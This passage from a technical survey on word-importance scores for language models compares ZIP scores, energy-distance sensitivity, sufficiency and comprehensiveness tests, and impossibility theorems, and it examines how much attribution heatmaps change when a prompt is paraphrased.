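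$$\mathrm{ZIP}(w_i) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} d_t(P, P_{ij})$$

where $d_t$ is 1 if the two answers to question $t$ differ and 0 if they agree. For translation, $d_t$ is the change in a standard measure of translation quality.

Because answers also vary by chance, Gohari Sadr and colleagues run the original prompt as many times as there are variants and compare the two sets of results using the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The test ranks all the results together and checks whether those from one set tend to rank higher. A word counts as significantly important if chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5 percent of the time.

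The first test of the ZIP score used 20 prompts with a known key word, such as "Say the word green". On GPT-4o mini, the key word got the highest ZIP score in 90 percent of the prompts. LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model to the results of many random deletions, ranked the key word highest in 60 percent. These are easy cases because the key word is usually also the answer, so they are weak evidence that the score works for words like "think", which affect an answer indirectly.

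The main experiments covered seven prompts and four models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. For "Let's think step-by-step" on GPT-4o mini, the highest-scoring word depended on the task:

| Questions | Accuracy | Highest-scoring word | ZIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (algebra) | 68.26% | step-by-step | 28.44 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.59% | step-by-step | 5.83 |
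| Big Bench (common-sense reasoning) | 96.93% | think | 3.80 |

Nouns made up 47 to 66 percent of the significant words, depending on the model. When 15 people chose the words they considered most important, their choices agreed better with the scores for the two GPT models than with those for Llama 2 and Mixtral.

The scores were much higher on tasks the model found hard, with correlations above 0.9 in absolute value. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions have more effect on difficult tasks. But a model that is unsure of an answer may also change it when given the same prompt again. One longer instruction tells the model to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer". On AQUA-RAT, "answer" scored 27.66, "sure" 27.61 and "right" 26.44. Three such different words are unlikely to have almost the same effect, so most of each score probably reflects how unstable the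 answers were in general. The significance test accounts for this instability, but the score does not. One could correct the score by subtracting the rate at which repeated runs of the original prompt disagree.

The ZIP score also has no sign. A high score shows that answers change when the word does, but an engineer still has to check whether they get better or worse. In "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", "step-by-step" had the highest score on both mathematics datasets, yet the researchers found a case in which deleting it improved GPT-4o mini's accuracy.

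### Separating a word's effect from chance

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a score that accounts for chance variation in a model's answers. The method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a token with one that has a similar embedding, then generates many answers to both the original and the changed prompt. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should count as nearly the same.

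The score is the energy distance between the two groups of answers. If $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between answers, it can be written as

$$E = 2\,\bar{d}(\text{original}, \text{changed}) - \bar{d}(\text{original}, \text{original}) - \bar{d}(\text{changed}, \text{changed})$$

Suppose the answers within each group differ by 0.20 on average. If answers from different groups differ by 0.21, then $E$ is 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02, and the word hardly matters. If they differ by 0.45, $E$ is 0.50. The method also gives a p-value, the probability of a distance at least this large if the replacement had no effect.

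Rauba and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt for a system that advises doctors. They list the five words with the largest effects, none of which are statistically significant. A heatmap without a significance test would still have shown those five words in the darkest colours.

The check can also miss real effects because the method averages p-values over several replacements. If one replacement has a p-value of 0.01 and another 0.59, the average is 0.30, which hides the first effect. Replacements can also have very different meanings from the original word. The nearest neighbour of "increase" might be "decrease", and Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reliable neighbours are hard to find.

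Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. The rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. They read this as evidence that models are sensitive to different words. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since words without a detectable effect are ranked more or less at random. Either way, word scores from one model are a poor guide to which words matter for another.

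Underscores, synonyms and embedding neighbours have the same role here as baselines in integrated gradients, and each gives a different comparison. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a single replacement by averaging over every token that could stand in that position. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

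$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_t P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)\; P(t \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 when asked for the capital of France. Suppose also that when the country is hidden, the rest of the question makes "France" 10 percent likely, and that other words give "Paris" an average probability of 0.01. The denominator is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, so "France" scores $\log(0.9/0.099)$, or about 2.2.

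Language models predict only from left to right, so they do not directly give the probability of a token in the middle of a prompt. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of the token given the earlier words by the probability of the later words once that token is in place, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The prompt never gets shorter, and unlikely replacements have little weight. But an exact calculation takes a lot of compute, because it needs a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Like Guide Labs' mask, the method also gives a low score to any word that the model can predict from its neighbours.

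### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

When researchers use deletion to check scores from another method, they usually measure two things. Let $r$ be the highest-scored words of a text $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability of the model's original answer $y$. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r \text{ alone})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

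If the scores are good, the top words should be enough to produce the answer, so the first difference should be small. The answer should also depend on those words, so the second difference should be large. The deletion test described at the start measures comprehensiveness using log-probabilities.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a probability of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" kept, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06. If deleting those two words instead, which leaves "a witty movie", gave a probability of 0.60, comprehensiveness would be 0.18.

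Sufficiency and comprehensiveness often disagree when several words in a text support the same verdict. "Gorgeous" may be enough for a positive verdict, but deleting it may change little because "witty" and "seductive" remain. A method that ranks "gorgeous" first would then score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

#### Damaged text

Both measures require running the model on text that nobody would write, such as "gorgeous seductive", so part of any fall in probability may come from the unnatural text rather than the loss of those particular words. Deleting random words might have caused the same fall.

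Basu and Chakraborty show that raw comprehensiveness scores can mislead. They applied deletion tests to the written reasoning of ten large models, removing whole steps instead of words. For Llama 70B on one set of common-sense questions, removing the steps ranked as important gave an apparently excellent comprehensiveness of 0.95, but those steps did better than randomly chosen ones in only 19 percent of comparisons. Across 120 such tests, comparison with random steps changed the verdict in 44 percent of cases, and the raw score was more favourable in nearly all of these.

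#### Keeping more of the text

One way to reduce the damage is to use all the scores, not just the top words. Zhao and Shan introduced a test in 2024 that uses scores from 0 to 1 as probabilities. To measure sufficiency, the test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it removes each token with that probability. Each measure is the change in the model's next-token probabilities, relative to the change when every embedding is zero.

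Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out a bias in this test. The expected number of words that it keeps is the sum of their scores. If one method gives the words of a 100-word prompt an average score of 0.6 and another gives them an average of 0.2, the test keeps about 60 words for the first and 20 for the second. The model is likely to do better with 60 words, even if they are not the most important ones. Some of their results on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B show how large the difference can be:

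| Scores | Words kept on average | Sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients. Value zeroing sets one token's internal representation to zero at a time and measures the effect. Random numbers scored much better than integrated gradients in this test, only because they were larger.

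Huang and Chan's remedy, which they published in January 2026, is to make every method keep the same expected share of the words. They raise all the scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04 have an average of 0.315. If the target is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 1/2, and the scores become 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. The researchers repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results into one number.

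After this correction, integrated gradients beat random scores on sufficiency for all three models in the study. Averaged over five datasets, it led by about 0.08 or 0.09 on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and by 0.09 on Llama 3.1 70B. No method was clearly the best on this measure. On comprehensiveness, integrated gradients led by about 0.09 on one of the two smaller models and tied with random scores on the other. On the 70B model it was slightly worse than random, at 0.366 against 0.377.

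Ordinary deletion and insertion tests gave a similar result. On Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and Chan removed words in order of their scores and measured how readily the model's answer flipped. Integrated gradients scored 0.245 and random order 0.231, where higher is better. When they added words back in order of importance, integrated gradients scored 0.153 and random order 0.213, where lower is better. Integrated gradients therefore had a much larger advantage over random order at restoring an answer than at flipping it. This may be because the texts repeat information, so the remaining words can often support the same answer. Huang and Chan also used only 16 points along the path, so integration error could have weakened the scores.

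Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models. However, for each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers it used after seeing which number did best on these same measures. The other methods did not have this advantage.

Most of the methods, including Grad-ELLM, beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the model needs a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. Either explanation is a problem for heatmaps, because users tend to look at a few dark words rather than half the prompt.

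### Comparing scores with random words

Basu and Chakraborty's own procedure compares each set of top-scored words with random sets of the same size. It keeps the top 20 percent of the tokens, removes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the original prediction remains:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

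In the film example, the empty text has a probability of 0.50, so "gorgeous" and "seductive" retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79 percent. The procedure then repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of words. If the chosen words retain a higher percentage than 46 of those sets do, their win rate is 92 percent. Useless scores would have a win rate of about 50 percent.

The procedure either deletes the remaining tokens, which shortens the text to "gorgeous seductive", or replaces them with tokens from other examples in the dataset, excluding tokens that reveal the correct label. The second method, retrieval infill, keeps the text at its original length but produces phrases like "gorgeous a seductive an". In the film example, infill lowers the win rate of the same two words from 92 to 68 percent.

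The study tested attention weights and simple gradient scores on seven models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using four English tasks. With deletion, the words a method chose did worse than random ones in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen of the 18 came from gradient scores, which often gave the most importance to function words at the start of a sentence. But on Llama 3.1 8B, gradient scores had a win rate of 97 percent with deletion and 90 percent with infill when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

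The choice between deletion and infill sometimes decided the result. Attention's win rate on the same sentence task was 86 percent with deletion and 43 percent with infill for Llama 3.2 3B, but about 77 percent with both for Qwen 2.5 7B. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both numbers and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the scores. The Jacobian Scopes benchmark had a similar weakness, because some of its results changed when padding replaced zero vectors.

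The tests on the largest models did not include integrated gradients because it needed too much memory. On the older model BERT, it ranked second of four methods on single sentences from film reviews but last on full-length reviews. It produced no statistically significant results on either dataset.

#### The wording of the prompt

Basu and Chakraborty also varied the instructions around the text. They gave GPT-2 the same task, labelling sentences from the film-review dataset SST-2 as positive or negative, with five different prompts:

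| Prompt | Accuracy | Attention win rate | Gradient win rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52% | 72.7 | 62.0 | +10.7 |
| Minimal | 59% | 43.4 | 55.2 | −11.8 |
| Question | 72% | 47.3 | 46.3 | +1.0 |
| Completion | 64% | 67.5 | 64.6 | +2.9 |
| Quoted text | 74% | 60.3 | 50.3 | +10.0 |

With the standard prompt, attention was 10.7 points better than gradients at identifying the important words. With the minimal prompt, gradients led by 11.8 points, and the words that attention selected were worse than random ones. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which method is better.

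The reversal is less striking because those two prompts had the lowest accuracy. Guessing would be right about half the time, so at 52 percent GPT-2 was hardly doing the task. Even so, the two prompts with the highest accuracy also gave different results. Attention led by 10 points with the quoted text but by only 1 point with the question, where both methods did slightly worse than random words. A method that works with one prompt may therefore not work with another prompt for the same task.

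### Equal accuracy, different scores

In an older study, *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested whether scores stay the same when the model changes in a way that hardly affects its predictions. They trained pairs of classifiers on top of language models such as BERT. Each pair shared the same design and training data, started from the same pretrained language model, and differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top. The two classifiers gave the same label to the vast majority of texts, and the study compared scores only on those texts.

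For each text, the researchers took the 25 percent of tokens with the highest scores from each classifier. They divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. They also compared a trained classifier with one whose top layers still had random values. These are the averages over four datasets and four language models:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
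|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 56 percent means the two lists shared about seven words in ten. Users of two equally accurate classifiers would often see different words highlighted. For integrated gradients, the overlap with an untrained classifier was almost as high, so many of the highest-scored words had little to do with what the classifier had learned about the task.

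Zafar and colleagues present the comparison as a practical version of the implementation invariance axiom, but that axiom applies only if the outputs agree for every possible input. These classifiers agreed on the labels of real texts, but could still differ in their probabilities and at the unnatural points between the baseline and the text. The results are therefore consistent with the axiom, but show how little it guarantees in practice. Some of the differences in importance scores may be correct, because two classifiers can rely on different words when several support the same label.

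In a second test, Zafar and colleagues deleted words in order of importance until the classifier's label changed. Every method did better than random order, even on untrained classifiers. Zafar and colleagues recommend measuring how well a method does on an untrained classifier before treating a good deletion result as evidence about a trained one. An untrained classifier still responds more to some words than to others, so faithful scores should predict its behaviour too. But this means a method can pass a deletion test without revealing anything about the task the classifier was trained to do.

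Deletion and gradient scores can also both give importance to a word that carries no evidence for the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that integrated gradients, Shapley values and deletion-based tests all give importance to suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the answer but help the model cancel out noise. Suppose one sensor reads 5 because the temperature is 3 and its error is 2, while a second sensor measures only the error. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first gets 3. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the readings scores of 5 and −2, and removing the second reading changes the output from 3 to 5. Both methods correctly show that the second reading influences the output. They would mislead only someone who took a large score to mean that the second reading, by itself, indicates the temperature.

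### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for some questions, even a better method of the same kind could not avoid the failures in these experiments. They treat the use of scores as a statistical test. The user has to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near a particular input, such as whether raising one feature slightly would raise the output, using only the scores. The test's sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability of a "no" when the true answer is no. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

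The theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* has four main assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, both qualify.
- The features are continuous numbers.
- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model could have many different shapes. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

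Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than the coin:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Both quantities are worst cases over all the models the user can't rule out beforehand. If, for every one of these models, a rule recognises at least 80 percent of the cases in which the output would rise, then for some of them it recognises at most 20 percent of the cases in which the output would not rise.

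Two models with a single input show why:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

$f$ and $g$ both go from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 1$, so by completeness the score must be 1 for both. But a slight increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$, because their gradients at $x = 1$ are 1 and −1. The score depends only on the total change from the baseline, so it doesn't determine how the model behaves near the input. The same argument applies to a model with several features if its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A complete and linear method then scores each feature by the change in its own function.

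The plain gradient is not complete, but it distinguishes $f$ from $g$ because the question is about very small changes to the input. Completeness makes scores easy to add up, but here it also makes them depend on a distant baseline, even though the question is about the input itself.

The result is that these methods can fail, not that they fail on every model. Bilodeau and colleagues also report that the theorem's conclusion applies in their experiments on neural networks with real data, which responds to the objection that trained networks are smoother than the examples in a proof.

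The theorem applies less directly to the words of a prompt. Embeddings are continuous, so it covers questions about small changes to them, but an engineer can only replace one token with another. Setting a word's embedding to zero is also not a small change, because it moves the embedding all the way to its baseline value. The theorem therefore does not rule out a useful link between scores and deletion in ordinary language models. Experiments are needed to test for one, and the results above are mixed.

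Given their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues propose starting from a specific task, such as finding how income affects the predicted chance that someone will default on a loan, or whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. They prove that for such questions, running the model many times on suitably chosen inputs can give better answers than SHAP or integrated gradients.

The same approach works for prompts. To find out whether "concisely" shortens a model's answers, a developer could take 50 typical user messages and generate three answers to each with the word and three without it, for 300 in total. The differences in length between answers to the same prompt show how much of the change could be chance. The result holds for that word, that model and messages like those 50. A different question, such as whether "briefly" would work better, needs new runs.

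## How far word scores change when a prompt is paraphrased

Paraphrase variance is the spread of word scores across prompts that mean the same thing but use different words. If a developer changes "concisely" to "briefly" in a prompt, the model may give the same answer while the heatmap looks quite different. This variance limits how much anyone can learn from a single heatmap. For example, a high score for "lawyer" in the prompt about Dave suggests that the model associates lawyers with golf. If the high score disappears when the prompt describes Dave as someone who practises law instead, it applied only to the original sentence.

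For a word $w$ that appears in all $K$ versions of a prompt, with score $s_k(w)$ in version $k$ and average score $\bar{s}(w)$, the variance is

$$V(w) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(s_k(w) - \bar{s}(w)\right)^2$$

If "three" scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in three versions, its average is 0.6 and its variance is about 0.047 (a standard deviation of 0.22). But the formula only works for words that appear in every version, and paraphrases often replace the words that people want to compare.

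### Comparing scores when the words differ

The small sentiment model from the "not good" example illustrates the problem if we add the word "bad". Let $b$ be 1 if "bad" is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$F = g - 2ng - b$$

The texts "bad" and "not good" both have an output of −1. With the empty text as the baseline, integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Text | "bad" | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
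| "bad" | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | 0 | −1 | 0 |

One way to compare two such rows $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|_2\, \|v\|_2}$$

The similarity equals 1 if the scores have the same proportions. Here every product $u_i v_i$ is zero, so the similarity is 0, even though the two texts mean much the same, have the same output and have correctly computed scores. If we treat "not good" as one phrase, its score is −1 + 0 = −1, the same as the score of "bad". Completeness guarantees this match because each phrase is the whole text. In a longer prompt, matching phrases can have different scores.

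Two invented prompts show how much the result depends on the comparison. The scores add up to 2.5 in both.

| First prompt | Score | Second prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | 0.2 | Name | 0.1 |
| three | 0.3 | three | 0.4 |
| vegetarian | 1.5 | without, meat | 0.9, 0.6 |
| dinners | 0.5 | dinners | 0.5 |

The word order differs slightly in the second prompt, "Name three dinners without meat", but each row pairs words or phrases with the same role. Common measures of agreement give very different results:

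| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Shared words only | "three" rises by 0.1, "dinners" stays the same |
| Overlap of the top two words | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, word by word | 0.18 |
| Cosine similarity, matched phrases | over 0.99 |
| Rank correlation, matched phrases | 1 |

Overlap is again the number of words in both lists divided by the number in at least one (the Jaccard index). The rank correlation is Spearman's, which for $n$ items without ties is

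$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. Looking only at shared words leaves out "vegetarian", the most important word in the first prompt. The word-by-word measures treat "vegetarian" and "without meat" as unrelated, so they mostly record that the wording changed.

Matching phrases is the best way to compare integrated gradients scores between a prompt and its paraphrase, because word scores can be added within a phrase. But researchers have to decide which phrases correspond, and the scores agree more easily when the phrases are longer. If the whole prompt counts as one phrase, the comparison covers only the total scores. Researchers should therefore match the phrases before they see any scores.

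### Why the scores change

The most obvious reason for word scores to change is that the model answers the paraphrase differently. If it suggests lentil curry for one version and mushroom risotto for the other, the two sets of scores explain different outputs, "lentil" and "mushroom". Computing scores for the same answer in both versions avoids this, although the model would not have given that answer to one of them.

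Paraphrasing a prompt usually changes the answer's probability, even if the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability rises from 0.44 to 0.60, the log-probability rises from −0.82 to −0.51. If the baseline output is the same, the scores must then add up to 0.31 more than before to satisfy completeness, so at least one of them has to change.

The baseline can also change with prompt length. A padding baseline has one padding embedding for each token, so an 8-token prompt and a 12-token paraphrase have different baselines. Suppose the target output is 2.0 for both prompts, 0.3 for eight padding tokens and −0.2 for twelve. The scores must then add up to 1.7 for the first prompt and 2.2 for the second. All-zero embeddings avoid this problem in Llama models, where they give every token a logit of 0 at any length. But the baseline output can still change with length if the baseline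 includes fixed instructions.

Tokenizers often split synonyms into different numbers of tokens. Suppose a one-token word scores 0.9, and its synonym has three tokens that score 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2. The synonym's token scores still sum to 0.9, but their average is 0.3 and their maximum is 0.6. Using the average or maximum as the word's score makes the synonym seem less important only because the tokenizer splits it.

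Repetition spreads credit over several words. Let $a$ and $c$ stand for two mentions of "vegetarian", either of which is enough to produce the right answer:

$$F = a + c - ac$$

Suppose a model's output is 1 when a word stating a requirement appears once or twice in the prompt, and 0 when the word is absent. Integrated gradients gives a single mention a score of 1. If the word appears twice and the model treats both mentions alike, each gets 1/2. A paraphrase that states a requirement twice can therefore halve the score of each mention without changing how strongly the model follows the requirement.

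Numerical error can also differ between versions of a prompt. With ten points on the path, the scores for "not good" added up to −1.2 instead of −1, while the score for "bad" was exactly −1 because its gradient is constant. The difference of 0.2 between the two phrases comes entirely from the approximation.

Finally, the model may really use the prompt differently. "Without meat" leaves open whether fish is allowed, so a model may draw more on other parts of the prompt to decide. Most people want to detect this kind of change, but they can recognise it only after accounting for the other kinds.

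### Synonym attacks on integrated gradients

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, looked for the worst case when they applied integrated gradients to reworded text. Their program took a text's most important words in turn and tried up to 50 near-synonyms for each. It discarded any version that changed the classifier's label or strayed too far from the original meaning, then kept the one whose scores differed most from the original's.

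The tests used small BERT-family classifiers and 500 texts from each of three datasets of film reviews and news. Integrated gradients was run with a padding baseline, 50 points and a sum over dimensions. Changing an average of less than 10 percent of the words lowered the rank correlation with the original scores by more than 20 percent. The tests also covered LIME.

One example changes "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick". The classifier labels both as negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57, or from about 3.9 to 0.3 in log-odds. If the log-odds were the target and the baseline output stayed the same, completeness would require the sum of the scores to fall by about 3.6. Requiring the label to stay the same therefore still allows a large change in the output being explained.

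Picking the worst candidate also lowers the reported correlation. Suppose the correlations for 50 candidate synonyms follow a bell curve with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest of the 50 would typically be about 0.79. That would be the result reported for an attack, whereas a developer who rewords a prompt without trying to disturb the scores would usually get a correlation near 0.90. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that small rewordings can disturb the scores of old classifiers, but they give no estimate of ordinary paraphrase variance in models that answer prompts.

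The closest related evidence is Zaman and Belinkov's comparison of sentences with their translations, where agreement depended heavily on the rule for combining dimensions.

### Measurements with other methods

Several newer studies edited prompts for language models and compared word scores before and after, using methods other than integrated gradients. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed or replaced some of the words in a prompt and measured how much the meaning of the answer changed. gSMILE then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to prompts closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as word scores.

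To test stability, they added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and calculated the overlap between the sets of important words before and after. They also scored the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" ten times without changing it, which shows how much the scores vary by chance:

| Model | Overlap after adding a token | Standard deviation over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.005 |
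| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.066 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.033 |

If the two sets of important words are the same size, an overlap of 0.62 means they share about 77 percent of their words, and 0.45 means about 62 percent. That is a lot of change for such a small edit. But the model whose scores varied least over repeated runs also had the highest overlap, so chance could account for much of the difference between models. Comparing the important words from two runs of the same prompt would show how much of the change came from the added token. The edit was also not a paraphrase, because it kept all the original words.

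Dehghani and colleagues treat high stability as desirable, which is reasonable if the edit has no effect on the model. But if the added token changes what the model relies on, faithful scores should change too.

#### Scores for redundant prompts

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, reject the idea that stable scores are always better. Their method, RISE, scores whole segments of a prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage. The score of segment $C_i$ is its share of

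$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid \text{all other segments})$$

where $T$ is the model's output and $I$ is conditional mutual information. This measures how much knowing $C_i$ reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the rest of the prompt. A segment that repeats another one should therefore score zero.

They tested the method with GPT-2 on 20 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and kept only versions with an unchanged answer:

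| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five | Credit split among duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Removing segments | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE had by far the least stable ranking. Sengupta and colleagues say this is intended, because the method moves credit away from text that has become redundant. They also give a good reason to distrust the high correlation for removal. In one example, removal gave 92 percent of the credit to the question, since the model can hardly answer without it. A method that ranks the question highest in every version will look stable even if it doesn't show which evidence the model used.

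The argument for RISE also has problems. If a prompt repeats a crucial instruction word for word, both copies score zero, even though removing both would change the answer. Integrated gradients would split the credit between them. Sengupta and colleagues also state as a general result that adding redundant text doesn't change the scores of the original segments. This contradicts their result on duplicates, in which copying a segment reduces its score to zero.

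The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Attention split credit among duplicates less than RISE did, the opposite of what Sengupta and colleagues conclude. Their appendix gives RISE a rank correlation of 0.69 for paraphrasing, 0.74 for duplication and 0.72 for reordering, and no average of these can be 0.31. The appendix uses more examples, which may explain some of the gap. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither 0.31 nor 0.69 is a reliable estimate of how much paraphrasing changes RISE scores.

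#### Scores for the turns of a conversation

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (September 2026), Subramanian, Islam and Khan trained a separate model to score how much each user message in a conversation contributed to a later unsafe answer. They then paraphrased the user messages, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and reported a rank correlation of 0.419 between the scores before and after. Conversations contain few messages, so small changes in order can change this correlation a lot. Among five messages, moving the top one to third place lowers it from 1 to 0.7.

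Unlike the others, this experiment includes labels for the messages that mattered. Paraphrasing lowered the model's F1 score for finding those messages from 61.9 to 46.9. (F1 combines the share of labelled messages that the model finds with the share of its choices that are correct.) If the labels still hold after rewording, many of the changes were mistakes rather than legitimate changes in which messages mattered. Within messages, the F1 score for finding the relevant passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0, so scores can be stable at one level of detail and unstable at another. Subramanian and colleagues used integrated gradients only for a comparison on the original wording, so the 0.419 is not direct evidence of how much integrated gradients scores vary under paraphrase.

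### How far apart paraphrases are inside a model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied why a model's output changes when a prompt is reworded. They did not compute word scores, but their results indicate how much the total of those scores can change.

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the lists of numbers that represent two paraphrases at some layer of the model, and let $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. For small differences, the gradient predicts the change in the log-probability of a token $y$:

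$$\Delta \log p(y) \approx \nabla \log p(y \mid h_0) \cdot \Delta h$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that such a product can't be larger than the two lengths multiplied together:

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla \log p(y \mid h_0)\|_2 \, \|\Delta h\|_2$$

For example, if the gradient is (3, 0) and the representations differ by (0.1, 0.4), the predicted change is 0.3 and the bound is about 1.24. The bound is larger because most of the difference lies in a direction that does not affect the output, so the change can be small even when the bound is high.

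Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. They presented each question in 12 formats, with introductions such as "Please answer the following question". In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient became smaller, but the bound still grew. They contrast this with an image classifier that moved pictures of the same class closer together through much of the network. They conclude that language models spread paraphrases apart where other networks would cluster them.

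That comparison is uneven because Liu and Chu rescaled every list of numbers from the image classifier to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without such rescaling. The lists in a language model often get longer from layer to layer, and if two lists double in length while the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also doubles. A distance of 70 may also be too large for the approximation behind the bound to be accurate, so the true change in output could exceed the bound.

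Liu and Chu also replaced one paraphrase's representation with the other's partway through Qwen1.5-4B. Without the replacement, the log-probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between two paraphrases. Replacing it a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73. They take this as evidence that the distance between the representations causes the change in output. But replacing the final representation would necessarily make the outputs identical, so a steady decline was to be expected.

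Given the figure of 2.49, the totals of the integrated gradients scores for two such prompts would also differ by about 2.5 on average if log-probability is the target and the baseline output stays the same. Part of this difference probably comes from the format. Some of the 12 formats end with "Answer:", after which a letter from A to D is a more natural continuation than it is in formats that stop after the last option. The correct letter can therefore become less probable because all four letters do. Using the difference between the logits of two letters as the target would remove much of this effect.

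#### Which edits matter most

Liu and Chu also compared the distances that different types of edit produced between the original and edited prompts. In most cases, spelling mistakes produced the largest distance, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing up to three words with synonyms. They suggest that spelling mistakes disrupt how the tokenizer splits words the most. Reordering many tokens had a larger effect than shifting a few.

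The paper's main text says such shifts matter more than replacing one token with a synonym, but its appendix says the reverse for every model. Whether an edit mattered more in the first or second half of the prompt depended on the model. In Qwen1.5, for example, the smaller models were more sensitive to edits in the second half and the largest to edits in the first.

None of these distances determines how much word scores change, because the scores depend on how the gradient differs between the two prompts. The output depends on the gradient and the distance. Two prompts can have the same output but different scores, as with "bad" and "not good".

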